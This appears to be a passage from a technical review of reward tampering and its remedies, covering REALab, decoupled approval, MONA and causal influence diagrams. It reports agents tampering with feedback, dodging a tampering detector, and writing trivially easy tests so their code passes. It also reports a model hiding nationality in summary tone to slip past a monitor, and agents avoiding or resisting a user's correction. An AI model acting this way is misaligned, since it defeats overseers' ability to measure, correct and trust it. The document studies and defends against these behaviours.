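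Uesato and colleagues also report two agents that learned by imitating demonstrations. Both tampered in 8% of episodes and earned returns of 14.0. Their demonstrations bypassed the registers, so these figures don't show how imitation copes with corruptible feedback. When the demonstrations passed through registers, returns fell to roughly a half for one agent and a quarter for the other. The register stored the demonstrator's action as a number, and an accidental knock could shift that number for the rest of the episode, so the agent learned to copy the wrong action. A constant shift does less harm to an approval agent, because its choice depends only on which action scores higher.

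Kumar and colleagues describe an imitation agent whose feedback did pass through a register. The agent gathered apples and left the blocks alone. In theory, it could have jammed the register at one value, which would have made the demonstrator trivial to imitate. The researchers didn't see this happen, and they weren't sure that the learning rule should encourage it.

### Opportunities on the way

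Approval is a score for how much the supervisor wants the agent to take a particular action now, given where that action will lead. An ordinary reward for an apple arrives only when the agent collects it, whereas approval for walking towards the apple arrives immediately. The learning algorithm can therefore use myopic optimisation, which means it ignores later scores by setting the discount factor to zero and favours the action with the highest approval at each step.

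Suppose each step towards the apples earns approval of 1 and each step towards a register earns 0. The register is three steps away, and grabbing it adds 10 to one reading. An agent that sums future readings, discounted by $\gamma = 0.9$ per step, expects $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$ from walking over and grabbing the register, but only 3.44 from four steps of apple collecting, so it heads for the register. A myopic agent, which considers only the next reading, compares 1 with 0 and heads for the apples. But if its path to the apples takes it next to the register, it compares 1 with 10 and grabs the register.

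According to Uesato and colleagues, the approval agents in Unlock Door tampered if and only if they came across a register while doing the task.

How much protection myopia gives therefore depends on the task. In Africa and Ting's lemma, tampering beats honest work even at $\gamma = 0$, because the agent can tamper immediately from any state. A personal assistant is in a similar position, since any message it sends might influence the user's rating. A myopic assistant could still flatter the user in a message the user is about to rate, but it wouldn't spend weeks changing the user's tastes to raise later ratings unless the individual steps earned high approval anyway.

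How much later rewards count also depends on how training combines them. *Process reward models* score every step of a language model's answer, and training normally credits each step with the sum of the scores that follow. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that crediting each step with the lowest of those scores instead substantially reduces hacking of the scoring model. This result concerns reward hacking in general, but the same rule should remove the gain from tampering that inflates a single reading, because the lowest reading would stay the same. Tampering that permanently raises the readings would still benefit the agent, because the lowest later reading would rise with the rest.

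### Penalising detected tampering

An obvious alternative is to keep ordinary reinforcement learning and punish tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering, using labelled episodes from standard agents, which tampered, and from agents with secure rewards, which mostly didn't. They then subtracted a penalty from the reward based on the network's estimate of the probability of tampering. If the estimate rose above 0.5, they ended the episode so that the agent couldn't make up for the penalty by tampering for longer.

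In advance tests, the detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent it hadn't seen before. It never cut short an episode by the agent with secure rewards. Adding the penalty to that agent's training reduced its accidental tampering from 6% to 2%.

An agent trained on register readings with the same penalty tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Standard agents moved one block into place, but this agent spun back and forth between the two blocks and nudged each one a little at a time, which the detector didn't recognise.

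The penalty didn't reduce the reward for undetected tampering, so training could still reinforce it. The detector's good earlier results came from agents that had never had a reason to evade it, so those results couldn't show how it would perform against agents that did.

This agent also took longer to start tampering than the standard agent. A designer who checked only early training might have concluded that the penalty worked.

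Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a finished agent, which would have worked here because the experimenters could still measure the corruption directly. For training, they recommend combining detection with a learning rule that doesn't reinforce the tampering the detector misses.

### Decoupled approval

In ordinary approval training, the supervisor scores an action after the agent takes it, so an action that tampers can corrupt its own score. Uesato and colleagues first consider having the agent describe each action to the supervisor and receive a score before acting. Tampering would then come too late to affect the action's score, but the agent would have to wait for a person at every step.

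Decoupled approval removes the wait by asking for feedback on an action chosen separately from the one the agent takes. One step of training works as follows.

1. The agent observes the state $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ and a query $k$ from the same policy, independently of each other.
3. It takes action $a$, while the supervisor gives a score for $k$.
4. Action $a$ may corrupt that score before the agent reads it.
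5. The learning algorithm uses the reading to change the probability of $k$, and not of $a$.

Decoupled approval builds on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents and on decoupled reinforcement learning, a broader approach that Everitt and colleagues developed in a 2017 paper. In decoupled reinforcement learning, an agent can receive feedback about a state other than the one it is in, so information about a corrupt state can also come from other states. Decoupled approval keeps the feedback on the current state, where it is more likely to be useful, but the feedback can be about an action other than the one the agent takes.

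In a simple example, an agent has two equally likely actions. One does the task and deserves approval of 1. The other tampers, deserves approval of 0, and adds 10 to whatever reading arrives at that step. The agent may read any of four values.

| Action taken | Reading if the query is the task | Reading if the query is tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

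Without decoupling, the query is always the action the agent takes. The agent sees a reading of 1 for the task and 10 for tampering, so its feedback favours tampering. With decoupling, tampering inflates readings about the task as often as readings about tampering, so the average reading is 6 for the task and 5 for tampering. The agent still tampers half the time at this stage, but its feedback now favours the task.

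The advantage doesn't depend on the two actions being equally likely. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, readings about the task average $1 + 10p$ and readings about tampering average $10p$. The difference is always 1, the same as the difference in true approval.

Uesato and colleagues prove the general result for policy gradients. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval, $c_{s'}$ the amount that the next state adds to the reading, and $\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ the probability of query $k$ under a policy with parameters $\theta$. The algorithm multiplies each reading by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$, the direction in which the parameters must move to make $k$ more probable. The average update is then

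$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities must add up to 1, so making some queries more probable makes others less so. This leaves the update the agent would have received without any corruption. The split into two terms is possible only because the corruption depends on $a$, which the agent drew independently of $k$. If $k$ and $a$ are the same action, the corruption and the direction of the update vary together, and the extra term doesn't vanish.

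The two-action case confirms this. Suppose one parameter controls the probability of doing the task. When both actions are equally likely, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is $0.5$ for the task and $-0.5$ for tampering. The average update without decoupling is $0.5\times1\times0.5-0.5\times10\times0.5=-2.25$, which makes tampering more likely. With decoupling, it is $0.5\times6\times0.5-0.5\times5\times0.5=0.25$, the same as with uncorrupted feedback.

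The proof applies only on average, so a single update can still reinforce tampering. Like ordinary policy gradients, decoupled approval also doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn the best policy. Uesato and colleagues tested the method in 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and four actions, where corruption was larger than the true rewards. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of its approver's true return. Decoupled approval succeeded in every world, while ordinary approval succeeded in 35%.

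### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Drawing the query and the action independently isn't always enough, as the decoupled Q-learning agents show. Both draws depend on the agent's policy, which changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering.

Suppose the agent from the two-action case tampers 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% of the time in the second. Readings average 10 for the task and 9 for tampering in the first half, and 2 and 1 in the second, so the task scores higher by 1 in both. But 90% of the queries about tampering come from the first half, when readings are high, and 90% of the queries about the task come from the second, when they are low. Pooled over both halves, tampering averages 8.2 and the task 2.8.

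A policy gradient update uses only the current policy, so it doesn't pool readings in this way. Q-learning keeps a running estimate for each action, which mixes readings from different phases. The correction weights each reading in inverse proportion to the probability of the query. Both phases then count equally for both actions, and the averages return to 6 and 5.

Uesato and colleagues ran Q-learning 100 times on a version of the two-action case, with random starting estimates. With the correction, the estimates favoured the task on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs. The uncorrected method reached that level in 15 runs, and ordinary approval never did. The uncorrected method did much better when the starting estimates made tampering unlikely, because the agent seldom saw the inflated readings.

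The correction also helped in Unlock Door, where it lowered tampering from 19% to 12%, still twice the baseline. Uesato and colleagues think the correction may work less well when a neural network makes the estimates, though they don't rule out other causes. Two agents with identical feedback and equally independent queries had different incentives because of one detail in the update, which an analysis of only what the designer rewards would have missed.

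### Corruption that depends on the query

The proof assumes that tampering shifts the readings for all queries by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption doesn't hold in many real settings. An action may instead raise the score specifically for queries about itself, and they call such actions "self-aggrandizing".

A personal assistant could easily take both kinds of action. If it tells a joke that puts the user in a good mood, the user may rate every proposal more generously, and decoupling removes the effect. If it convinces the user that a good assistant should flatter, the user's scores rise for flattery in particular. Drawing the query independently doesn't remove that effect, because queries about flattery still get the higher scores.

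In the two-action case, suppose tampering adds 10 only to readings about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, those readings average $10p$, while readings about the task stay at 1. At even odds, tampering averages 5 and the task averages 1. Training makes tampering more common if the agent tampers more than a tenth of the time, and rarer if it tampers less than that. So decoupling may still help when the assumption fails, provided the agent seldom tampers to begin with. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something like this explains their results in REALab, where the assumption doesn't strictly hold, but they haven't proved it.

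Tampering can also erase information instead of shifting it. Suppose it fixes every reading at 10. Queries about the task then score higher by $1-p$ on average, so their advantage shrinks as tampering becomes more common and disappears if the agent tampers all the time. The advantage also disappears on a capped rating scale once a user gives everything full marks.

The theorem by Everitt and colleagues described earlier shows that no learning rule can be reliable if corruption can take any form. Its proof compares a world with another in which the true rewards are reversed but the agent observes and does the same things. It compares the policy's *regret* in each world, which is the true reward the policy loses compared with the best policy for that world.

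Over $t$ steps, let the best possible total of true reward in the original world be $M$, the worst $m$, and the agent's own total $G$. In the mirror world the best possible total is $t-m$ and the agent gets $t-G$. Its regret is $M-G$ in the original and $G-m$ in the mirror world, and

$$(M-G)+(G-m)=M-m.$$

At least one of the two must therefore be $\frac{1}{2}(M-m)$ or more. Choosing the world where $M-m$ is largest gives the theorem's bound of half the maximum regret. For example, if the best total is 8 and the worst is 2, an agent that gets 7 in one world loses 1 there and 5 in the other.

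The same construction works for approval. If every true approval score were reversed and the corruption function reversed it back, the agent would observe the same scores for every query, so even a separately chosen query couldn't help it tell the two cases apart. Decoupled approval avoids the theorem only because it assumes that corruption adds the same amount to all scores, which can't reverse their order.

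### Supervisors who can see ahead

Myopic training depends on the supervisor's foresight. Its guarantee of good task performance assumes that the supervisor knows the environment well enough that the action they approve of most at each step leads to the highest long-term true reward. In Unlock Door, the network that supplied the approval came close to meeting this assumption because it had already been trained on the task. A human supervisor would have to make the same judgements unaided, and decoupling makes them harder because the supervisor has to imagine the results of actions the agent never took.

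Another obstacle is that each approval agent trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could score. Designers could ask for approval of larger actions, such as "go to the door" instead of a single movement. People would find these more natural to judge and would need to judge less often. But a single larger action may be enough to tamper with the feedback, and a myopic agent might come across such an action on an otherwise honest route.

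Decoupling can work even when the supervisor doesn't recognise tampering. In Unlock Door, the approval network wasn't designed to penalise tampering, yet decoupled agents learned to leave the registers alone. But the behaviour the supervisor prefers still matters. Uesato and colleagues also tested agents in Seek-Avoid, a task in which the agent collects some objects and avoids others. An approval network that took no account of tampering often tampered itself, and so did agents trained on its scores. Once they trained the network to avoid tampering, every approval agent tampered in only 1–3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for standard reinforcement learning. The low rates in Seek-Avoid are therefore stronger evidence for the value of a good supervisor than for decoupling.

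### Myopic training for language models

The argument for limiting what an agent optimises now applies to language models as well as to avatars that move blocks. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of classic safety tests into text games with an observed reward and a hidden one. Training on the observed reward widened the gap between the two. The models could already find a locally rewarding strategy, and they settled on it before discovering safer ones. These results cover reward hacking in general, but the same learning rule produced tampering in Unlock Door.

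Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed myopic approval into a training method for such models. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step the agent maximises

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent gets no credit for rewards that arrive later. If it plans ahead, it does so because the overseer approved of the plan.

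MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an unintended reward. Ordinary training credits the preparatory step with the reward that comes later. Under MONA, that step must earn the overseer's approval on its own, so the agent has no reason to take it if the overseer sees no use for it. This holds even if the overseer doesn't realise that the step prepares for a hack.

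Farquhar and colleagues express this as a theorem about what an agent has an incentive to control. They define an agent as having an incentive to control something if its action affects that thing, which in turn affects the agent's objective. An ordinary agent has this incentive for all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has it only for the state that immediately results from its action, and for the reward and approval for that step. It therefore still has an incentive to mislead the person about to give the approval, which is consistent with approval agents in Unlock Door grabbing registers next to them. MONA doesn't decouple the query from the action, so it doesn't protect against tampering that happens within one step.

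The clearest tampering experiment was Camera Dropbox, a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with another object, it can push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates taken from the data released with the original experiments. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes, and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA never used this exploit and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

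Farquhar and colleagues also trained versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then wrote poor code that passed them. This is closer to tampering than to gaming because the model weakened the process that would score its code, though writing the tests was part of its job. MONA used the same rewards but didn't credit the test-writing step with the code's later success. Models trained with MONA earned a lower observed reward but did better on held-out tests.

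In the other task, a model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which the monitor missed. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The model was evading a monitor that worked as designed, so this is gaming. Models trained with MONA scored about as high as possible without using nationality.

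### Approval that depends on results

Letting the overseer see some consequences, instead of having to predict them all, can bring hacking back. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task by replacing the overseer's judgement of a summary with the result that a second model, which was no longer learning, achieved when it used the summary to decide on the loan. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the second model to take nationality into account, and the good result then counted as approval.

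Farquhar and colleagues describe this arrangement as conceptually related to decoupled approval, because the agent can no longer coordinate with its later self. But it can still influence whoever finishes the job, and the approval then rewards the whole hack. This happens even though the agent remains myopic, because the approval signal now includes the later reward.

They therefore want approval to reflect whether a plan seems good in advance, not how it turned out. At one extreme, the overseer approves only of steps they could follow up themselves. At the other, the overseer watches the whole task play out in the real world and passes the final reward back as approval, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Each move towards real results should give the overseer better information and the agent more ways to hack. Other researchers have proposed moving in the opposite direction,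 by showing overseers simulated outcomes to reduce sycophancy, a kind of hacking that often takes only one step. A designer may therefore have to choose whether to make single-step or multi-step hacking harder.

### The cost in task performance

A MONA agent should earn less observed reward than an ordinary agent trained perfectly on the same task. How this affects its performance depends on how well the observed reward measures success at the task. In the programming experiment, the ordinary agent earned its extra reward by hacking, and the MONA agent wrote better code without it. When the observed reward is accurate, earning less of it means doing the task less well. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, so training on human approval would probably never have taught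 it.

In theory, MONA need not reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the long-term value of a policy that is optimal under the reward the designer specified, MONA also finds a policy that is optimal under that reward. If the approval perfectly predicted camera-based rewards, it would include the value of blocking the camera, and MONA would learn to block it. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers instead computed approval from a policy that did the task honestly. A second proof shows that if approval reflects the value of an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, again measured by the specified reward.

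Imperfect approval can still train an agent to do its task well without hacking. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, a fully myopic agent did the task less reliably. Letting it optimise over a few more steps restored its performance, but too many steps brought back hacking. Even with a lot of noise, some settings gave good performance without hacking. Researchers can find such a setting easily in a toy world where they can recognise the hack, but doing so is much harder when they can't.

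In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems with MONA. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, so the likely loss of performance wasn't worth it. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to find them.

Heath tested approval from a trained model instead of perfect approval. He trained two classifiers on examples from Camera Dropbox, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. The best agent never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

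The result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. As Heath points out, an agent that rarely completes anything has little chance to hack. His agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he ran most settings only once. The learned approval also relied on labelled examples of hacking, so it worked partly as a hack detector, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer needn't know what the hack looks like. With longer training, the agents might have learned either to do the task or to block the camera.

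## Objectives that give no reason to tamper

Decoupled approval changes which action the feedback is about. A designer can also change what the agent maximises so that tampering wouldn't help, even if the agent could easily reach its feedback mechanism. Everitt and colleagues describe several such objectives in their 2021 paper on reward tampering, and check each one with a causal influence diagram, which shows what can affect what when an agent makes a decision.

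### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain the diagrams with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The system tries to make the person as fit as possible. It can't measure how active they are, so it relies on a step counter. The diagram has three kinds of node:

- a decision, which the agent chooses (the recommendation);
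- chance events, which it doesn't choose (the person's activity and the step count);
- a utility, which it tries to maximise (the person's fitness).

Arrows connect causes to their effects. Activity affects the step count and fitness, and the recommendation also affects fitness. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The agent knows the step count when it chooses a recommendation, so an arrow runs from the step count to the recommendation. The arrows never form a loop.

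These arrows represent causation, not just correlation. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of rain and a slippery pavement. A slippery pavement is evidence of rain, but making a pavement slippery doesn't make it rain, so the arrow runs only from the rain to the pavement.

An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if the agent can affect it and it can affect the reward. In the diagram, it must lie on a directed path from a decision to a utility, meaning a path that follows the arrows forward. No directed path leads from the calorie recommendation to the step count, so the system has no reason to choose a recommendation for its effect on the counter.

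Suppose the system could first remind the person to wear the step counter. The reminder would affect the step count, which would affect the recommendation, which would affect the person's fitness. This causal path passes through the system's own later decision, the recommendation. In such cases, according to Everitt and colleagues, the agent's only reason to influence something like the step count is to learn more from it. The system would benefit from a more accurate step count, but not from an inflated one.

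A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because it doesn't show how strong the effects are. If the designer has drawn every relevant arrow and there is no path, there is no incentive, whatever the strength of the effects. A path shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, an agent may be able to alter its reward function and still have no reason to, because the function already gives every state the maximum reward.

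### Rocks and diamonds

In Everitt and colleagues' main example, an agent in a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds. At each step, the agent's observed reward is

$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\Theta_{\text{rock},t}\times(\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

Each $\Theta$ is either 1 or −1, and the two make up the agent's reward function. The grid has a square for each $\Theta$, and stepping on it flips its sign. The function starts out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both values.

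The table shows the reward per step that the agent can gain in a simplified grid with one rock and one diamond, once the objects are in place.

| In the goal area | Intended function | Initial function | After switching the diamond value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A standard agent maximises the rewards it will observe. Without tampering, it can get at most 1 per step, whether or not the user corrects it. If it switches the diamond value and brings in both objects, it gets 2. In the diagram, one path runs from its first action to the later reward function and then to the later reward. The designer wants the agent to earn reward only through the other path, from its actions to the positions of the objects and then to the reward.

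### Judging the future by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues trace one solution, current-reward-function optimisation, to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. At step $k$, a standard agent tries to maximise the sum of future rewards $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where each state is scored by the reward function in force at that time. An agent using current-reward-function optimisation instead maximises the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_k)$, where every future state is scored by the reward function it has at step $k$.

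1. It predicts which states each possible plan would lead to.
2. It scores those states with its current reward function.
3. It takes the first action of the best plan.
4. At the next step, it starts again with whatever reward function it has then.

At the start, this agent scores every plan using the column for the initial reward function. Switching the diamond value and bringing in both objects scores 0, while bringing in only the rock scores 1, so the agent has no reason to switch the value. It still pursues the wrong object, because removing the incentive to tamper doesn't correct a bad reward function.

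Whether the agent accepts correction depends on how it treats the fourth step. When it plans, it can either anticipate changes to its reward function or ignore them. If the reward function does change, the agent may undo its own work, for example by removing a rock it had pushed into the goal area.

An agent that anticipates changes to its reward function expects the user's correction to make it bring in the diamond, which scores −1 by its current function. It can score 1 by bringing in the rock instead, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks. The path in its diagram runs from its first action to its later reward function, then to its later action, the resulting state, and the reward that its current function assigns to that state. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the only reason such an agent can have for influencing its reward function is to preserve it.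 The agent therefore has no reason to inflate its reward, but it does have a reason to resist correction by avoiding the user, which counts as tampering under their definition.

Clark (2026) argues more broadly in *The Veto Variable* that if an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected, people's power to override it makes it less likely to achieve that goal, almost whatever it is. The agent could reduce this risk without harming anyone, by influencing the people in charge or making itself indispensable. Clark acknowledges that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what an agent will do.

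An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function plans as if it will keep using the current one. Its diagram has no path from the later reward function to the rewards it is maximising, so the agent has no reason to seek or avoid the user. In the grid, it passes the user on its way to the rocks, the user corrects its reward function, and it then gathers diamonds.

The drawback of this indifference is that the agent wouldn't go out of its way to be corrected, and it would step on a square that switches its values if that square lay on its shortest route. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two variants depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

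Both variants require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could inspect it, an agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. Rewards must also depend on the state of the world, not on later versions of the reward function. The variant that anticipates changes further requires that the reward function carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

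### Learning the reward function without steering it

An agent that ignores later changes can't prepare for them. Everitt and colleagues also examine agents that expect to learn more about what the user wants and plan accordingly, but have no reason to influence what they learn in favor of a particular answer.

One of these designs is direct learning. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it can't observe, and treats the user's messages or corrections as evidence about that function. The user's data can affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions. As with the step counter, changing the data helps the agent only if it makes the data more informative. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that knows the user's correction is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible.

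Suppose the agent initially considers rocks and diamonds equally likely to be the target and believes the user names the right one nine times in ten. If the user says "diamonds", the agent's confidence in diamonds rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the agent forges that message, it learns nothing about the target and its confidence should stay at 0.5, because the message would be the same whatever the user wanted.

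This works only if the agent's model of the data allows for forgery. If the designer leaves that out, a corrupted message will raise the agent's confidence to 0.9 just as a real one would. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this part of the model from experience. The designer has to supply it, as the earlier theorem about corrupted rewards suggests. One existing proposal assumes that users act more or less rationally to get what they want, but corrupted data needn't follow that pattern.

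A programmer can also implement direct learning wrongly, by having the agent form a best guess from the data so far and use it to score all its plans. Everitt and colleagues point out that this produces an agent that ignores later changes. A direct learner has to work out, for each possible future, what it would have learned by then.

The other design uses a counterfactual reward function. The designer chooses a safe policy that should have little influence on the user. The agent then predicts which reward function it would have ended up with under that policy, and maximises its rewards. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent can predict that the user would then have corrected its reward function, so it gathers diamonds.

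This prevents the agent's actual influence on the user from affecting the function that scores its plans. The designer also doesn't have to specify how the data relate to the intended reward. But the agent must be able to learn the process that produces the user's updates, and that process must be the same whether the agent follows the safe policy or its own. Both designs also need versions of the earlier assumptions about privacy, information and what rewards depend on.

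Neither design guarantees that the agent will treat its user well or accept every correction. An agent that wants information might interrogate someone forcefully. A direct learner may dismiss a valid correction if it wrongly models the correction as uninformative, and a counterfactual agent may disregard one that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest making the agent ignore possible changes to the learning process. If the process caused problems, the user could then replace it, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

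### False inputs to a sound reward function

An agent may leave its reward function alone and feed it false information. In a second version of the grid, the agent and its reward function receive a view of only four squares near the agent. The agent can add a fake diamond to this view by visiting a certain square, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. The fake moves with the agent, so the agent can go to the goal area and earn reward for a diamond that isn't there.

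Judging the future by the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because that function also scores the picture as a diamond. The path now runs from the action to how the camera represents the world, then to the observation, then to the reward.

In principle, a reward function could avoid the problem by using the full history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some policy with no random choices reliably does the task. In this grid, it would give reward only if the agent moved up once, then right once, and stopped. The agent could still tamper, but it would gain nothing by doing so. This design isn't very practical, since a designer who could list the right actions could program the agent to take them. It also doesn't protect the reward function from being replaced.

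A more promising design, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, calculates the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. The agent's observations inform those beliefs but no longer determine the reward directly. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its own camera should still believe that there is no diamond behind the picture.

However, the agent might then alter the model that produces its beliefs. An agent that anticipates changes to this model may have a reason to preserve it. If the agent instead plans as if its current model will stay in use, there is no causal path from later versions of the model to its reward. This second variant requires that the model affect the world only through the agent's actions and that the reward function stay fixed.

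The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence that a diamond is present as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first model would interpret the second model's 90% confidence as 10%. Even with a fixed model, an agent could game a reward function that misinterprets some of the agent's beliefs.

Finally, the agent's beliefs must represent the parts of the world that matter to the task. In the grid, the agent can clear its view by trying to add a fifth fake object, so keeping track of where the real diamonds are helps a model trained to predict future observations. If the agent could never see the diamonds again, the model would not need to represent them.

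### Would the designs work at any level of capability?

Everitt and colleagues say that, for reward tampering, their designs are "robust to arbitrary increases in agent capability". They contrast this with isolating or encrypting the reward process, which a sufficiently capable agent may be able to get around. An agent that gains nothing from tampering has no reason to try to get around a defence, however capable it is.

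This follows if the diagram is complete, however capable the agent is, but greater capability can make a complete diagram harder to draw and may make omissions more serious. A gridworld agent's reward function is easy to keep private, but a much more capable agent might negotiate with people or programs that inspect its reward function before trusting it. Changing the function would then affect how they treat the agent, so the diagram would need an arrow from the reward function to the world, and the argument would no longer hold.

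The designs also depend on how well the agent predicts the effects of its actions. An agent that doesn't realise an action will damage its sensor may take that action while trying to do its task. Better predictions help, but they don't fix a wrong reward function. A more capable agent that is wrongly rewarded for gathering rocks will gather them more efficiently. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to specify a good reward function. They also consider only the objective that the designer specifies, which may differ from the one a trained network comes to pursue.

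### Tampering as a side effect

An agent with no reason to tamper with its feedback can still do so as a side effect of other actions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) points out that designs of this kind therefore assume the feedback mechanism is stable, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to do it serious harm. Earlier papers hadn't acknowledged this assumption. The paper compares a stable mechanism to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in exactly the right places but survives being used as a mallet. A reward sensor that breaks whenever it gets wet isn't stable if the robot works near water.

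Their own method extends the approach to anything that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political views. The designer picks a default action, and the agent estimates how the person's views would have developed after that action. It then calculates the reward for its real action as if the person had those views. The real action therefore can't affect the reward by changing the person's views, but its other effects still count.

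In the earlier example of the addictive game, the assistant's objective would score the evening as a 3, not a 9, if the user's tastes would have stayed the same after the default action. But it is hard to know how those tastes would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't measure these effects beyond a single time step, so the agent needs a causal model that the designer has reason to trust.

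Even with a perfect model, the assistant could change the user's tastes as a side effect. This explains an apparent conflict with Carroll and colleagues, who associate the 2021 paper's approach with judging an agent by the user's initial preferences. In their earlier example of the reluctant poet, the assistant gains nothing by changing the man's preferences, but the best way to satisfy his initial ambition changes them anyway. The assistant has no incentive to change them under the diagram criterion, but Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition. For them, an incentive for influence exists whenever every best policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing.

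They also doubt that regular updates would solve the problem of holding people to old preferences. If the developer later asks users what they want, the users may repeat the same preferences because the AI has helped keep them in place.

### Tests on learning agents

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) turned the idea of judging changes by current values into a training method that checks an experience before letting the agent learn from it. They write that none of the earlier papers they cite on the idea evaluated it in practice.

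1. The agent takes an action and observes a reward. If the reward is close to what its learned reward model predicted, it accepts the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It estimates how well each copy would do, using its current reward model and its current estimates of long-term value.
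4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

The researchers tested this in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. One gridworld was a version of rocks and diamonds with a switch that raised the observed reward for each rock from −1 to 10. Standard agents exploited the flaws in these environments, while agents using the new method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The tasks included tampering with rewards or sensors and other kinds of reward hacking, so the overall result doesn't measure tampering alone.

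Training for several steps before comparing the copies was essential. Comparing the agent before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent hacking. The agent's behaviour changed only once its value estimates were already higher for the hack, and by then the check also came out in favour of the hack.

The method also needs initial experience that contains no hacking. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected it in versions where hacking was impossible. For the robot tasks, random movements were enough, because they rarely triggered the flaws. In one gridworld, 300 steps of initial training prevented hacking in every run, but without initial training the method did no better than standard training.

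The method also depended on the agent's model of the world. In a gridworld about watering tomatoes, where a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato, the method worked only when the researchers gave the agent a model that tracked the real tomatoes. In most of the other tasks, the agent could test the two copies in the true environment. An agent in the real world couldn't do that without risking the damage it was trying to predict. The researchers tried a learned model in only one simple gridworld, where it was good enough.

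The simpler method of dropping the check and freezing the reward model after the initial training often worked as well. Agents trained this way matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Performance collapsed where the frozen model contained errors. In one robot run, the agent's predicted reward rose far above the achievable maximum while its true performance collapsed.

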